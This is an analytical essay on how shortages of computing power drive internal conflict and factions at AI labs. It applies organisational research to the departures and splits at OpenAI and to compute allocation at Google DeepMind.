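A lab that is short of chips while a competitor releases a better model faces a threat as well as a shortage. In *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) proposed that an organisation whose vital interests are threatened tends to fall back on what it already knows how to do, because its people take in less information through fewer channels and control passes to fewer people higher in the hierarchy.

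In a lab, this would probably lead leaders to concentrate on the flagship model, the main one the lab sells, and hear less from everyone else. If three people now make decisions that thirty used to make, a researcher with an unusual idea has fewer people to approach. Access to those three, or an ally who has it, becomes more valuable. Centralisation would then increase the lobbying that Milgrom and Roberts described.

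Centralisation could also end a conflict. *Content and process* points out that top executives care less than division heads about the fate of any one unit, and have the authority to move resources out of failing projects. A clear decision from someone both sides consider neutral may leave them nothing to fight over. Centralisation seems most likely to create factions when people think the decision-maker already belongs to one side.

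The evidence that threats cause rigidity is limited. Staw and colleagues based their argument on earlier research on individuals, groups and organisations and collected no new data. They also allowed that rigidity could be useful as well as harmful. Some older studies of small groups, by Lanzetta (1955) and Torrance (1967), suggested that people under stress become more receptive to information from others, whatever their status. More than four decades after the original paper, *Old Habits Die Hard*, a literature review by DeBode and colleagues (2025), still listed as open questions which threats make organisations rigid and under what conditions.

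### Why chips are harder to share than money

Most organisations can divide a shortage among their departments. If a university cuts every department's budget by 5%, each can cut travel and leave a post unfilled for a few months. Four features of compute make a shortage harder to share at an AI lab.

Large training runs can't shrink much without becoming different experiments. A run that lasts several weeks, like those Kafonek and Dorsey describe at Runway, needs many chips throughout, and halving that number may make it too slow or too small to be worth doing.

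Small grants of computing power may also fail to settle whether an idea works. If a method does badly on a small model, its critics can conclude that it doesn't work, while its supporters can reply that the model was too small, and both may be reasonable. In most scientific disputes, evidence eventually persuades people or makes their position hard to defend, but here the losing side can keep saying for years that its idea never had a fair test.

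Because nobody can measure a project's value before it runs, a rejected team also has no agreed number to check its leaders' judgement against.

Finally, a refusal can have lasting consequences. A team without chips produces no results, so it has a weaker case at the next budget meeting, and its ambitious members may move to a better-supplied team. After a few rounds, the research programme may end without anyone deciding to close it. How often this happens inside frontier labs is unknown, but researchers who believe it could happen to them have good reason to fight over a quarterly budget as if their programme's survival depended on it.

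### Ten teams and forty units

Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute and ten research teams. Each team needs 10 units for its project, and anything less is useless. At first, every team gets what it needs. The teams may disagree about whose project is best, but the disagreement doesn't affect how much compute each team gets.

Then the lab starts a flagship run that takes 60 units. Split equally, the remaining 40 would give each of the ten teams 4 units, too few for any project to succeed. Equal division is normally the easiest way to keep the peace, but here it would waste all 40 units, so someone has to choose which four projects to fund.

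Suppose a successful bid is worth 10 weeks of work to a team, and lobbying for it takes 3 weeks. If nobody lobbies, the research leader picks four teams at random. If some teams lobby, the leader picks from those teams first.

| Who lobbies | Expected result for a team that lobbies | Expected result for a team that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 4 weeks (a 40% chance of 10) |
| One team | 7 weeks (10 minus 3) | 3.3 weeks |
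| Nine teams | 1.4 weeks | 0 |
| All ten teams | 1 week (4 minus 3) | – |

Each team does better by lobbying, whatever the others do. But when all ten lobby, each has a 40% chance of winning, the same as if none did. The lab still runs four projects, worth 40 weeks of work in total, and its teams have spent 30 weeks competing for them. Economists call this kind of waste rent-seeking. They developed the idea to explain why companies spend so much to win favours from governments. Milgrom and Roberts argued that it applies to any central authority with discretion, including the head of a private firm.

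The lobbying would be worthwhile if it helped the leader choose better projects. Suppose the projects differ in value and 10 weeks is only the average. To make up for the 30 lost weeks, the four winners would have to be worth 17.5 weeks each. This is possible, because a good proposal does contain information about a project's value. But effort spent making weak projects look strong makes proposals less informative.

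So far the teams are acting separately. Now suppose an executive who attends the budget meeting can guarantee a team a place among the four. When there were 100 units, the executive's support was worth nothing to a team, because every team got its chips anyway. With 40, it raises the team's chance from 40% to 100%, which is worth 6 weeks of work. Because of the shortage, the executive can now offer a team something valuable without personally giving anything up.

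In return, the executive gets loyalty. A team whose chips depend on a sponsor wants the sponsor to win other arguments too, about hiring, release dates or the next flagship model, even when the team has no strong view on them. Teams without a sponsor have a reason to find one. The lab sets budgets again every quarter, so the alliance is worth maintaining between meetings. The lab then has factions, and people who used to disagree about one experiment are on opposite sides of most questions.

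How a lab allocates computing power affects whether shortage produces factions. In Ai2's old queue, researchers inflated their jobs' priority and hoarded computing power, which Ai2 called a tragedy of the commons. They could do both without allies, and Ai2 reported no factions. Alliances become more useful when a few people set the budgets, because researchers then have more reason to lobby those people together.

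The teams could also take turns. If each project needs its 10 units for one quarter, every team can have two quarters out of every five, and nobody needs a sponsor. Rotation works well when results keep their value. But in a race to release the best model, a result that arrives nine months late may be worth very little, so a team may reasonably see a delay as a refusal.

### When shortage doesn't divide people

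Shortage sometimes leads people to cooperate. The ten teams could pool their units, as researchers at Google Brain pooled their credits. Three teams with 4 units each would have enough for one project, with 2 units left over. Pooling works only if the teams' projects are similar enough to combine and their members expect to share recognition for the result.

A shortage can also make priorities clearer. *Content and process* summarises a study in which Gaba and Greve found that airlines responded more strongly to poor safety records when profits were low. Replacing aircraft costs money, so safety and profit conflict in the short term, but an accident could destroy the company. When the company's survival was in question, managers prioritised the goal they thought essential to it. A lab in trouble might unite in the same way if its staff agree on what would destroy it, but some may fear falling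 behind competitors while others fear releasing something unsafe.

Cyert and March originally expected struggling companies to innovate more, because problems prompt people to search for solutions. The evidence they had in 1963 didn't support this, which is partly why they turned to slack to explain innovation. Later research suggests that some slack helps innovation but too much may hurt it, so a lab with unlimited chips might not be better run.

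Ample resources don't prevent conflict either, since business units with overlapping responsibilities compete even in successful companies. *Content and process* describes a dispute at Motorola in which the head office and a new division saw a technology as an opportunity, while an older unit saw it as a threat. The company eventually separated the units, which let each concentrate on its own technology. More money for both units would probably have made the older one feel more threatened.

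Conflict may also be useful. In *Who Gets Power--and How They Hold onto It*, Salancik and Pfeffer argued that politics is one of the few ways an organisation can adjust to reality, because power tends to move to the people who can deal with its most important problems. On this view, if a product team gains influence as a lab's need for revenue grows, that is a sign the lab is adapting. The argument is less convincing once a group has enough power to protect its budget after the lab's most important problems have changed.

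The university findings could overstate or understate how readily factions form in AI labs. Academic departments last for decades, their professors often have tenure, and their budgets tend to follow last year's. Labs reorganise often, and an unhappy researcher can leave for a competitor, which may end a conflict before a faction forms. Many lab employees also own shares, so they gain when the company does well even if their own project loses. But a team with too few chips may be unable to do its work at all, whereas a university department with a small budget can still teach. Some lab employees also believe that their colleagues' work could endanger the public, a kind of disagreement that the budget studies didn't examine.

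### How to tell a compute conflict from another kind

People inside a lab may fall out over chips, what the lab should build, broken trust, or who is in charge. These conflicts can look alike from the outside because each involves complaints about resources and some resignations. The signs in the table are inferences from the research and the example above.

| Source of the conflict | When it flares up | Who takes sides together | What more chips would do | Where people go if they leave |
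|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | When a large run starts or a budget shrinks | Teams that lost chips, even if their views differ | Ease it within a few budget rounds | To employers offering more chips |
| Beliefs | When the lab decides what to build or release | People with the same views, including those in well-supplied teams | Little, or make it worse if the chips go to work they oppose | To places that share their views, even with fewer chips |
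| Trust | When people discover a broken promise or concealed facts | People who feel misled, across teams and opinions | Little, unless the chips were what the lab had promised | To leaders they consider honest |
| Personal power | When the lab makes appointments or changes who reports to whom | Followers of particular leaders | Start an argument over who controls them | Wherever their leader goes |

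Adding chips seems like the cleanest way to test whether a shortage is causing factions, but a faction that formed over compute may outlast the shortage because its members have by then developed shared loyalties and grievances. If the conflict continues after new capacity arrives, that is evidence against the shortage as the reason it is continuing, but weaker evidence about what started it.

Many real conflicts will fit more than one row. If a lab promises a team a share of its chips and doesn't deliver, the team loses both compute and a reason to trust its leaders. Comparing it with a team that took an equally large cut but was promised nothing can help separate the two effects. If the second team reacts much less strongly, the broken promise probably caused most of the first team's reaction. A team may also read a small budget as proof that leaders don't believe in its work, in which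 case the chips matter partly as a sign of what leaders believe.

What people say when they leave is useful evidence, but they have reasons to choose one explanation over another. Someone who lost a budget fight may describe it as a matter of principle. Others who left over principle may talk about chips because outsiders can understand a number more easily than a long argument about risk. Budget requests, messages and meeting notes from before the dispute became public are more reliable, because the people who wrote them didn't yet know how they would want to explain it.

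The most informative comparison would be between teams in the same lab that hold similar views but have different supplies of chips. If only the teams short of chips join the revolt, the shortage is probably the main cause. If people with plenty of chips also join, and give up those chips by leaving, a shortage can't explain their decision.

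## How far did computing power cause the splits at OpenAI?

OpenAI has had four main splits. Elon Musk, a co-founder and its largest early donor, left in 2018. A group around Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, left in 2020 and 2021 and founded Anthropic. The board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he returned five days later. In 2025 and 2026, several senior people left, some of them after losing arguments over chips.

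Computing power was a direct cause of part of the last split. It mattered indirectly in the first, and there is little sign of it in the other two, which were about trust and who was in charge. The evidence for the early years is unusually good because Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI brought out old emails, private notes and sworn testimony. But in May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits of his complaint, as Fortune (2026) reported.

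### Musk and the price of a bigger computer

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and by the summer of 2017 its founders expected to need far more computing power than donations would buy. OpenAI (2024) published their emails from that summer as part of its defence. In June, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and later chief scientist, told Musk that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly, and that OpenAI needed ten times as many GPUs (the chips that train AI models) within two months. In July he estimated that OpenAI had 600 GPUs and Google Brain had around 100,000. He thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, would take less than $10 billion of hardware.

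Musk replied that they should find the cheapest way to stop compute from being a constraint. After a meeting in July, another co-founder, Greg Brockman, noted that Musk had told them to do what they needed to about GPUs. Musk and the others also agreed, according to OpenAI, to set up a for-profit company to raise the money, but they fell out over who would control it.

Musk wanted to be chief executive and majority shareholder. In a September 2017 email he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he expected this to change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 people. He told the jury much the same about his majority stake, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. A week after that email, Sutskever and Brockman replied that the structure gave him a path to absolute control over AGI. Nine minutes later Musk answered that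 he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to stay.

If the other founders had wanted compute above all, they could probably have had it. Musk proposed folding OpenAI into Tesla, with a budget that OpenAI puts at a billion dollars straight away and more each year, but they turned him down. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) reproduces notes from November 2017 in which Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever would rather stay a nonprofit than join Tesla, and that they wanted Musk out. He put OpenAI's needs for 2018 at $150 million at most, and added that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". So the shortage that started the talks was mostly a forecast, and by November it wasn't slowing the researchers down.

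Musk gave a different reason for leaving. He told his co-founders in January 2018 that OpenAI was certain to fail against Google, and when he left the next month, according to OpenAI, he said that only Tesla could raise enough money. He may well have believed this, since that December he still said OpenAI had no chance of mattering without billions of dollars a year. At the trial, Sutskever gave a similar reason for setting up OpenAI's for-profit arm: "If there's no funding, there is no big computer" (quoted in AI News, 2026).

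The expected bill for hardware therefore explains why the founders were renegotiating OpenAI's structure. Without it, they might have argued about control years later, or never. But it doesn't explain why the talks failed. The two sides' accounts at the trial also suggest that the failure had other causes. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Altman testified that Musk wanted control and wanted it to pass to his children, while Musk presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission. OpenAI chose which documents to publish, and Musk's lawyers read Brockman's notes as proof that he hid his plans, but this dispute is about honesty and doesn't change the conclusion about hardware.

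### The people who founded Anthropic

The usual explanation for Anthropic's founding is that its founders thought OpenAI did not take safety seriously enough. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter and Altman's biographer, found plenty of evidence for this. She also found personal slights and power struggles, above all between Amodei and Brockman, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach*.

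One of these struggles was over OpenAI's main language-model project. According to the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya's retelling of the Journal's story, Amodei kept Brockman off the project, and Amodei's sister Daniela, who co-led it, offered to step down rather than let Brockman join. On another occasion, Altman accused the siblings of plotting against him by encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback. When a third executive denied knowing anything about it, Altman denied having made the accusation, and the Amodeis started shouting at him.

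In sworn testimony from October 2025, posted online as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever added that Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever said he didn't know the exact terms, but they seemed unfair to him, and he blamed Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting them.

A fight over who may work on the most important project is partly a fight over resources, since whoever ran all research would presumably have had a large say over its chips. These accounts link the dispute to computing power only in this indirect way, and nobody in them complains that Amodei's team had too little. The group also left a lab with a large cluster for a company that did not yet have one, which would be odd if their main grievance were a lack of chips, though an ambitious leader might accept a year or two of shortage in return for full control. The main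 caveat is that these memories come from people who now run competing companies and have spent years attacking one another.

### The board fires Altman

Distrust of Altman was common to the Anthropic split and the 2023 crisis. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) reports that Amodei and Sutskever both compiled memos about his conduct, which the New Yorker investigation described as an accumulation of alleged deceptions.

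In a 52-page memo to the three independent directors, Sutskever accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, undermining his executives and setting them against each other. He testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, and had waited until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly with him. Helen Toner, one of the directors, testified that there was no single cause for Altman's removal, and described a pattern related to honesty and resistance to the board's oversight (Newsday). Mira Murati, the chief technology officer at the time, testified that Altman told one person one thing and another person the opposite (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). A law firm working for the new board later concluded that trust between the old board and Altman had broken down, but that nothing he had done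 required his removal.

One episode in the memo does concern how research was run. Sutskever testified that Altman told him and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would work. Control over research compute may have been at stake, but Sutskever described the problem as lying. Pachocki sided with Altman in the crisis and resigned on the night Altman was fired (Victor and Efrati, *Three Senior OpenAI Researchers Resign as Crisis Deepens*). When Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, Pachocki replaced him as chief scientist (Metz (2024), *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*).

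It is possible to trace even this crisis back to chips. OpenAI needed billions of dollars for compute, so it took investors' money, so it had to sell products, and the rush to sell them strained relations with a board whose job was to protect a nonprofit's mission. Some of that is probably true. But the same chain leads to almost everything OpenAI has done since 2019, and it doesn't explain why the directors acted in November 2023 or who joined which side. The weekend after the firing, they discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever was very unhappy about it, and the directors who had just voted with him were much more open to the idea. What divided them was whom they wanted in charge. (The Superalignment team, a safety group that Sutskever co-led, did have a grievance about chips, but it became public only in May 2024.)

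### "A fierce conflict about compute"

The clearest statement by a participant that people at OpenAI fought over chips is a 2024 post on X by Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder. He wrote that he and Barret Zoph, then a vice president of research, had "a fierce conflict about compute for what later became o1", OpenAI's first reasoning model. Reasoning models work through a problem step by step before answering. Zaremba posted this just after Zoph, Murati and the chief research officer, Bob McGrew, announced on the same day in September that they were leaving.

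He gave no details, so it isn't clear who wanted the chips for what, and he did not say that the conflict drove Zoph out. Altman said the three made their decisions independently and amicably. Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024), in *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI*, found several other strains that autumn, including rushed launches, clashes with Brockman and suspicion of Murati left over from the firing. Murati's spokesperson denied that stress or management problems played any part in her exit.

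Zoph later joined Murati's start-up, Thinking Machines, but he and several other researchers returned to OpenAI in January 2026. A former colleague told Fortune (2026) that the move had more to do with money than anything else. Fortune suggested that access to computing power may also have mattered, because new labs don't have vast clusters. Researchers who left OpenAI because they lacked chips had few places to go that could offer them more.

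### The refusals of 2025

*OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, a February 2026 Financial Times report that appeared in The Irish Times, drew on interviews with ten current and former employees. They said that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. Researchers had to apply to top executives for computing credits. Several people close to the company said that, over the previous few months, researchers who did not work on language models were often refused credits or given too few to find out whether their ideas worked. The teams behind the video generator Sora and the image generator DALL-E felt neglected. One person said that other projects unrelated to language models had closed over the past year. A former senior employee recalled feeling like "a second-class citizen to the main bets", and another person said that work outside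 the central teams had become increasingly political.

In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. Google's Gemini 3 had just outperformed OpenAI's models on independent benchmarks, and Claude had become much better at writing code. The code red probably made it harder to challenge the priority given to ChatGPT, but it can't have started the refusals, since some of the complaints date from earlier in 2025. One former employee said that the race to have the best model every quarter requires a company to do what it knows best. Staw and colleagues predicted that organisations under threat would behave in almost exactly this way.

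Jerry Tworek announced his departure from OpenAI on 5 January 2026. In nearly seven years there, he had worked on its first coding models and GPT-4, and built the team behind its reasoning models. NDTV Profit's *'Hard To Do At OpenAI'* (2026) quoted his farewell note at length. In it, he wrote that he wanted to explore types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI and that he had loved his time with the team, but he did not mention chips.

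People close to Tworek told the Financial Times that he wanted to work on continual learning, which means building models that keep learning from new data without forgetting what they already know. They said he repeatedly asked for more compute and staff, leaders turned him down, and the dispute ended in a stand-off with Pachocki. People familiar with the dispute said Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's specific approach and thought OpenAI's existing language-model architecture was more promising. Techmeme's *OpenAI VP of research Jerry Tworek is leaving*, a one-line summary of reporting by Wired's Maxwell Zeff, also cites sources who said OpenAI had sided with Pachocki in a dispute over research direction.

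The dispute was probably about both compute and science, and each disagreement made the other worse. With chips to spare, Pachocki could have let a respected colleague test an idea he doubted. OpenAI's computing power had been growing very fast, but Tworek still couldn't get what he wanted, so growth alone had not created spare capacity. Tworek was also asking for staff, though, and a leader who thinks an approach is wrong may not want good researchers working on it even when chips are available. More compute would have made the refusal less likely, but it might not have prevented it.

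Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected the general picture. He said that long-term, foundational research still accounted for most of OpenAI's compute and investment, and included hundreds of projects that researchers had started themselves. The complaints could still be accurate, because much of the long-term research Chen described, which aimed at an automated researcher, could be work on language models. That would leave a video or robotics team with very little. His claim is also hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that only about half of OpenAI's compute went to R&D of any kind in 2025. Either that estimate is too low, or nearly all of OpenAI's R&D counts as foundational, or Chen meant most of its research compute. He gave no numbers that would show which explanation is right.

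The Financial Times grouped other departures with this shift, but the reported reasons for two of them did not involve chips. Two people said Andrea Vallone, who led research on model policy, had the impossible mission of protecting the mental health of users who grew attached to ChatGPT. Tom Cunningham, an economist, suggested that his team was moving from impartial research to work that promoted the company.

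There is also little sign that the shortage produced factions. Tworek, the Sora team and the DALL-E team all wanted compute that went to language models, but nothing in the reporting shows that they acted together. The people who did act together were Amodei's group in 2020 and Altman's opponents and supporters in 2023, when trust and control were at stake.

### How much to believe people who left

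Accounts like these, from any lab, should be discounted because the people who give them are self-selected. A researcher who asked for chips and got them has no reason to resign or call a reporter, so ten interviews can establish that refusals happened but not how common they were. It helps that some of the ten still worked at OpenAI. It would help more to know what share of requests leaders refused inside the language-model teams, since those teams may have been short of chips too.

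Anonymity makes it hard to tell how many independent witnesses there are. Even named sources may not be independent, as Sutskever's memo shows. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. He believed what she told him about Altman's past and about a disputed safety review, and it didn't occur to him to check with the other people involved. Anyone who treats his memo and her testimony as separate sources is therefore partly counting her twice. He told the lawyers that he had since learned how much first-hand knowledge matters.

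People can also remember a lost scientific argument as politics. A researcher whose proposal was rejected can't easily tell whether the chief scientist was funding the most promising work or protecting his own programme. Pachocki may have been right about continual learning, but nobody can tell without the experiment.

The company's account also calls for caution, because Chen was speaking for a business that has to persuade investors, and OpenAI chose which emails to release during a lawsuit. Testimony is most credible when it goes against the witness's interests. Sutskever still owned a stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers, yet he stood by his account of why he had wanted Altman gone. Careful reporting is fairly reliable too. When lawyers read Sutskever two claims from Hagey's account of the firing, he confirmed that he had been waiting for the right balance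 on the board, but corrected the claim that he had expected employees to cheer. He said he had expected them not to feel strongly either way.

### What became of Sora and the people around it

OpenAI's actions later in 2026 are better evidence than anyone's recollection, and they support the employees on the main point. On 24 March the company said it would close the Sora app, website and service for outside developers. It wanted to focus its staff and computing power more narrowly, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). In an internal memo reported in The Decoder's *Disney pulls out of OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI explained that Sora would not move into ChatGPT either, because it needed the compute more urgently for its core priorities. Disney, which had agreed in December to take a $1 billion stake in OpenAI, withdrew.

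*OpenAI Cleaned House and Threw Out Sora, Disney, and More* (Harvey, 2026) reports that, according to employees, Sora had been using a great many GPUs. The Sora team could still have been neglected, because the chips that serve a popular video app's users don't help researchers build the next model. The research team survived the closure with a new purpose. OpenAI told Information Age that it would continue to work on simulating the physical world to advance robotics. This somewhat supports Chen's claim that OpenAI still funds long-term research.

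Bill Peebles, who led Sora, announced his resignation on 17 April. He wrote, "Cultivating entropy is the only way for a research lab to thrive long-term," which reads as a plea to leave room for ideas outside the main plan. Kevin Weil left at the same time, as other research teams absorbed his group, OpenAI for Science. OpenAI had just raised $122 billion, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI sees executive departures amid enterprise pivot, pullback from 'side quests'* (2026), so a lack of money was not the reason it was closing projects.

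By August the press was calling the departures an exodus, but they differed more than that word suggests. The table gives the reported circumstances of eight of them, mostly from Expansión's *La directora de ética de OpenAI se va en plena fuga* (2026). The last column is an inference.

| Month | Who | Reported circumstances | Part played by compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Jerry Tworek, reasoning models | Leaders refused his requests for chips and staff | Direct, alongside a scientific disagreement |
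| April | Bill Peebles, Sora | OpenAI had closed his product | Probably large |
| April | Kevin Weil, OpenAI for Science | Other teams absorbed his group | Possible |
| April | Srinivas Narayanan, enterprise applications | Wanted more time with his family | None reported |
| April | Kate Rouch, marketing | Recovery from cancer | None |
| July | Joshua Achiam, chief futurist | Thought he could work on AI safety from outside a frontier lab | None reported |
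| July | Johannes Heidecke, Safety Systems | Left while OpenAI was merging its safety teams with research | None reported |
| July | Fidji Simo, applications | Poor health; became a part-time adviser | None |

Compute plausibly played a part in three of the eight splits, and later departures don't change that assessment much. In October, OpenAI parted with three researchers who it said had mishandled sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The head of its data centres had left by the start of September, after OpenAI split most of his job among three other executives, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues*. His job was to bring in more computing power, but the reported trouble was over who had authority for that work.

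## What happened at Google when researchers, Gemini and paying customers shared the same chips?

In May 2026, current and former Google employees told Bloomberg, in the report that the Los Angeles Times carried, that computing power at the company goes mostly to people with high-priority projects, such as improving Gemini. Google should have less reason for internal conflict over computing power than any other frontier lab, since it designs its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), runs a large cloud business, and supplies chips to its competitors Anthropic and Meta.

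### Why owning chips doesn't create spare ones

Google designs TPUs, but the manufacturing limits described earlier still apply to it. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, called the number of silicon wafers entering production a "fundamental" constraint, according to PPC Land's *Sundar Pichai's candid take on AI, search, latency and Google's $180bn bet*. In an October 2026 interview, he said that Google's present compute reflects decisions he made in 2024 and that everyone in the industry wishes they had planned for twice as much (main points listed in Big Technology's *Far from RSI?*). Alphabet's capital spending was high enough to push its free cash flow below zero for the first time since it went public in 2004, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*.

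Google also has a buyer for almost every chip. Its cloud business took in $24.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up 82% from a year earlier, and customers had signed contracts for about $514 billion of future work, according to Outlook India's *Google Cloud Is "Forgoing" Revenue For AI Research, Says Sundar Pichai*. Google's search business wants TPUs as well. "Inside Google, every TPU has three suitors," the AI researcher Oren Etzioni told Bloomberg.

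This probably explains why Google is short of chips even though it has so many. A company that can rent out idle chips at rising prices has very little of the slack that Cyert and March described. When Google lends chips to a researcher with a doubtful idea, it can't rent them to a customer or use them for another experiment.

Customers face shortages too. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* that Google limited Meta's use of Gemini in June 2026 because demand exceeded its capacity, and that Meta told its staff to conserve tokens. But large customers usually have contracts, while researchers have only internal budgets. When demand is higher than planned, exploratory research is the easiest work to postpone, because Google doesn't owe the results to anyone outside the company.

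### Two labs become one

Until 2023 Google had two main AI labs. At Google Brain, researchers pursued passion projects with little supervision and bought chips on the internal market described earlier. DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, was managed more from the top down. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged the two labs to catch up. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, ran the combined lab, and Jeff Dean, who co-founded Brain, became its chief scientist. Its most important project was Gemini.

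Google still keeps a pool of computing power for individual researchers, according to Andrew Dai, who left the lab to found a start-up. The pool shrinks when Google trains a large model, so researchers compete for less computing power.

Researchers lost freedom after the merger, but the merger may not have caused most of that loss. Former employees told Bloomberg that researchers had always angled for more compute, and that until fairly recently models were small enough that a meaningful project needed much less. As models grew, Brain's credits would have covered a smaller fraction of a useful experiment even if Brain had stayed independent. Top-down management didn't always leave researchers short of compute, either. DeepMind's leaders wanted AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go, and Ioannis Antonoglou had ample computing power when he worked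 on it there.

The merger probably did the most harm to researchers whose ideas the leaders didn't want. Before it, they could at least hope that the leaders of Google's other lab would disagree.

### Paused projects and ideas nobody proposed

In 2024, a large training run held up some research projects for about a quarter, which led some people to abandon their work, according to Dai, the only source for this account. This is the clearest case at Google of a shortage directly stopping research, since the run needed chips that the projects would otherwise have used. Why people then gave up is less certain. Some may have fallen too far behind a competitor, and others may have already doubted their projects.

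In the summer of 2025, Dai photographed a board game he was playing and asked Gemini who was winning. Neither Gemini nor rival models could tell. He wanted to build AI that understood images better, but after discussing the idea with colleagues he concluded that he would never get enough computing power for it at Google. He left and founded Elorian, which works on visual reasoning.

By this account, Dai gave up before anyone refused him. A lab that counted only rejected requests would miss cases like his, so its managers could believe they turned down few good ideas while researchers quietly dropped them. But nobody knows whether Google would have said yes. Dai's colleagues may have judged the queue correctly or just repeated what everyone in the office assumed.

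Those who stayed often adapted by choosing short-term questions that might help the next Gemini, as Dai described. Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023 and is now chief scientist of the start-up Goodfire, said top labs use a carrot and a stick. He said researchers who work on language models get compute, promotion and a share in the glory of the big training run, while those who don't may get no chips at all. He was speaking about the leading labs in general, so his remark is weak evidence about any particular decision at Google, but it does explain how a lab can redirect people without ordering anyone to change projects.

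Antonoglou later joined the Gemini effort, where he felt that Google gave too little computing power to post-training, the stage at which developers refine a model after its main training run. He and his colleague Misha Laskin believed that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, was the next frontier, and they weren't sure Google would pursue it. They left in 2024 and founded Reflection AI.

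They were probably right about the method, since the reasoning models that OpenAI released later that year depend heavily on it. But their disagreement with Google was about science as well as chips, much like Jerry Tworek's with OpenAI. More compute might have kept them at Google for a while, but it wouldn't have given them control of the research programme.

Dai, McGrath, Antonoglou and Laskin all went to start-ups, which have to convince recruits and investors that researchers are better off there. The four therefore have some reason to make Google's allocation of compute sound worse than it was. Compute also wasn't decisive for everyone who left, since Anna Goldie went even though Google had offered her more of it to stay.

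### Who could change an allocation

Google describes its process for allocating computing power as rigorous and ongoing. But Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, sometimes overrides it to move computing power to projects he thinks are important, people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal for the October 2026 report in the Hindustan Times. Reuters interviewed seven people with knowledge of Gemini's development for *Google's DeepMind shakeup reflects drive to make Gemini an AI leader*, published in The Indian Express. One said that Brin, who holds no executive title, had used his implicit power as co-founder to push resources towards areas such as recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI. Google declined to answer Reuters' questions about his involvement.

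If Brin can overturn a budget, a team that loses in the formal process has a reason to approach him, and the winners have a reason to worry. His judgement may still have been good. Brin later named models' help in developing their successor as one of the main innovations behind Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released in the autumn of 2026. In the transcript Kantrowitz published, *Sundar Pichai*, Pichai confirmed that this help had been important, though both men had an interest in saying so. A formal process might have taken longer to back that work.

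Hassabis also expressed frustration that long-term research got too little compute, people familiar with the matter told the Journal. Although he headed the lab, by then he didn't have much control over how Google divided its chips. Two of Reuters' sources said he had handed management of Gemini to deputies shortly after getting it started in 2023. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, had overseen model development for more than a year before he formally took charge, and one source said Brin backed him.

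The shortage may also have damaged Gemini itself. Two of Reuters' sources said that limited computing capacity and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders had left fewer resources for coding, which turned out to be critical. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) cites an engineer with a different emphasis, who thought Google was preoccupied with protecting search and beating OpenAI at chat, and missed how important coding would become. The two explanations are compatible, because a shortage forces leaders to rank their priorities and they can rank them wrongly. With more chips, the mistake would have done less harm. But the shortage can't fully explain why Google fell behind, since Gemini 3 led the field in November 2025, when Google was already rationing compute among its researchers.

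These accounts give better evidence of factions than anything reported about chips at OpenAI. Bloomberg found that access to computing power influences which leaders Google's researchers align themselves with, and the Journal described researchers in Mountain View, where Google is based, as fiercely divided over which projects deserve computing power. According to three of Reuters' sources, staff under some senior leaders, including Dean and his fellow Gemini co-lead Oriol Vinyals, had unusual freedom to do research that didn't directly serve Gemini. Such a leader closely resembles the sponsor in the example of the ten teams.

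These alignments would be factions if they lasted from one decision to the next, but it is less clear that they did. The employees who visibly organised did so over military work, an objection that more TPUs would not have settled. More than 580 signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider a deal that let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks, and a group in London began a union drive in May 2026. Nolan traces that drive to Google's decision in 2025 to drop a pledge about weapons and surveillance.

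### Noam Shazeer leaves again

David Luan complained that Noam Shazeer couldn't get the chips to build a giant language model at Google Brain. When Shazeer returned to Google in 2024, he became a co-lead of Gemini, which should have given him priority for chips. Less than two years later, according to the Journal, he told one of his teams in a note that Google had cut the team's allocation in favour of another project. He left for OpenAI shortly afterwards.

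He announced the move on X in June 2026 and made no complaint. He called the decision difficult and said he was proud of what he and his colleagues had built, according to Hindustan Times' *Google spent $2.7 billion to rehire AI legend Noam Shazeer*. Google thanked him for his contributions and wished him well. He leads research on model architecture at OpenAI, according to Hindustan Times' *Star Google researcher joins OpenAI in coup for ChatGPT creator*.

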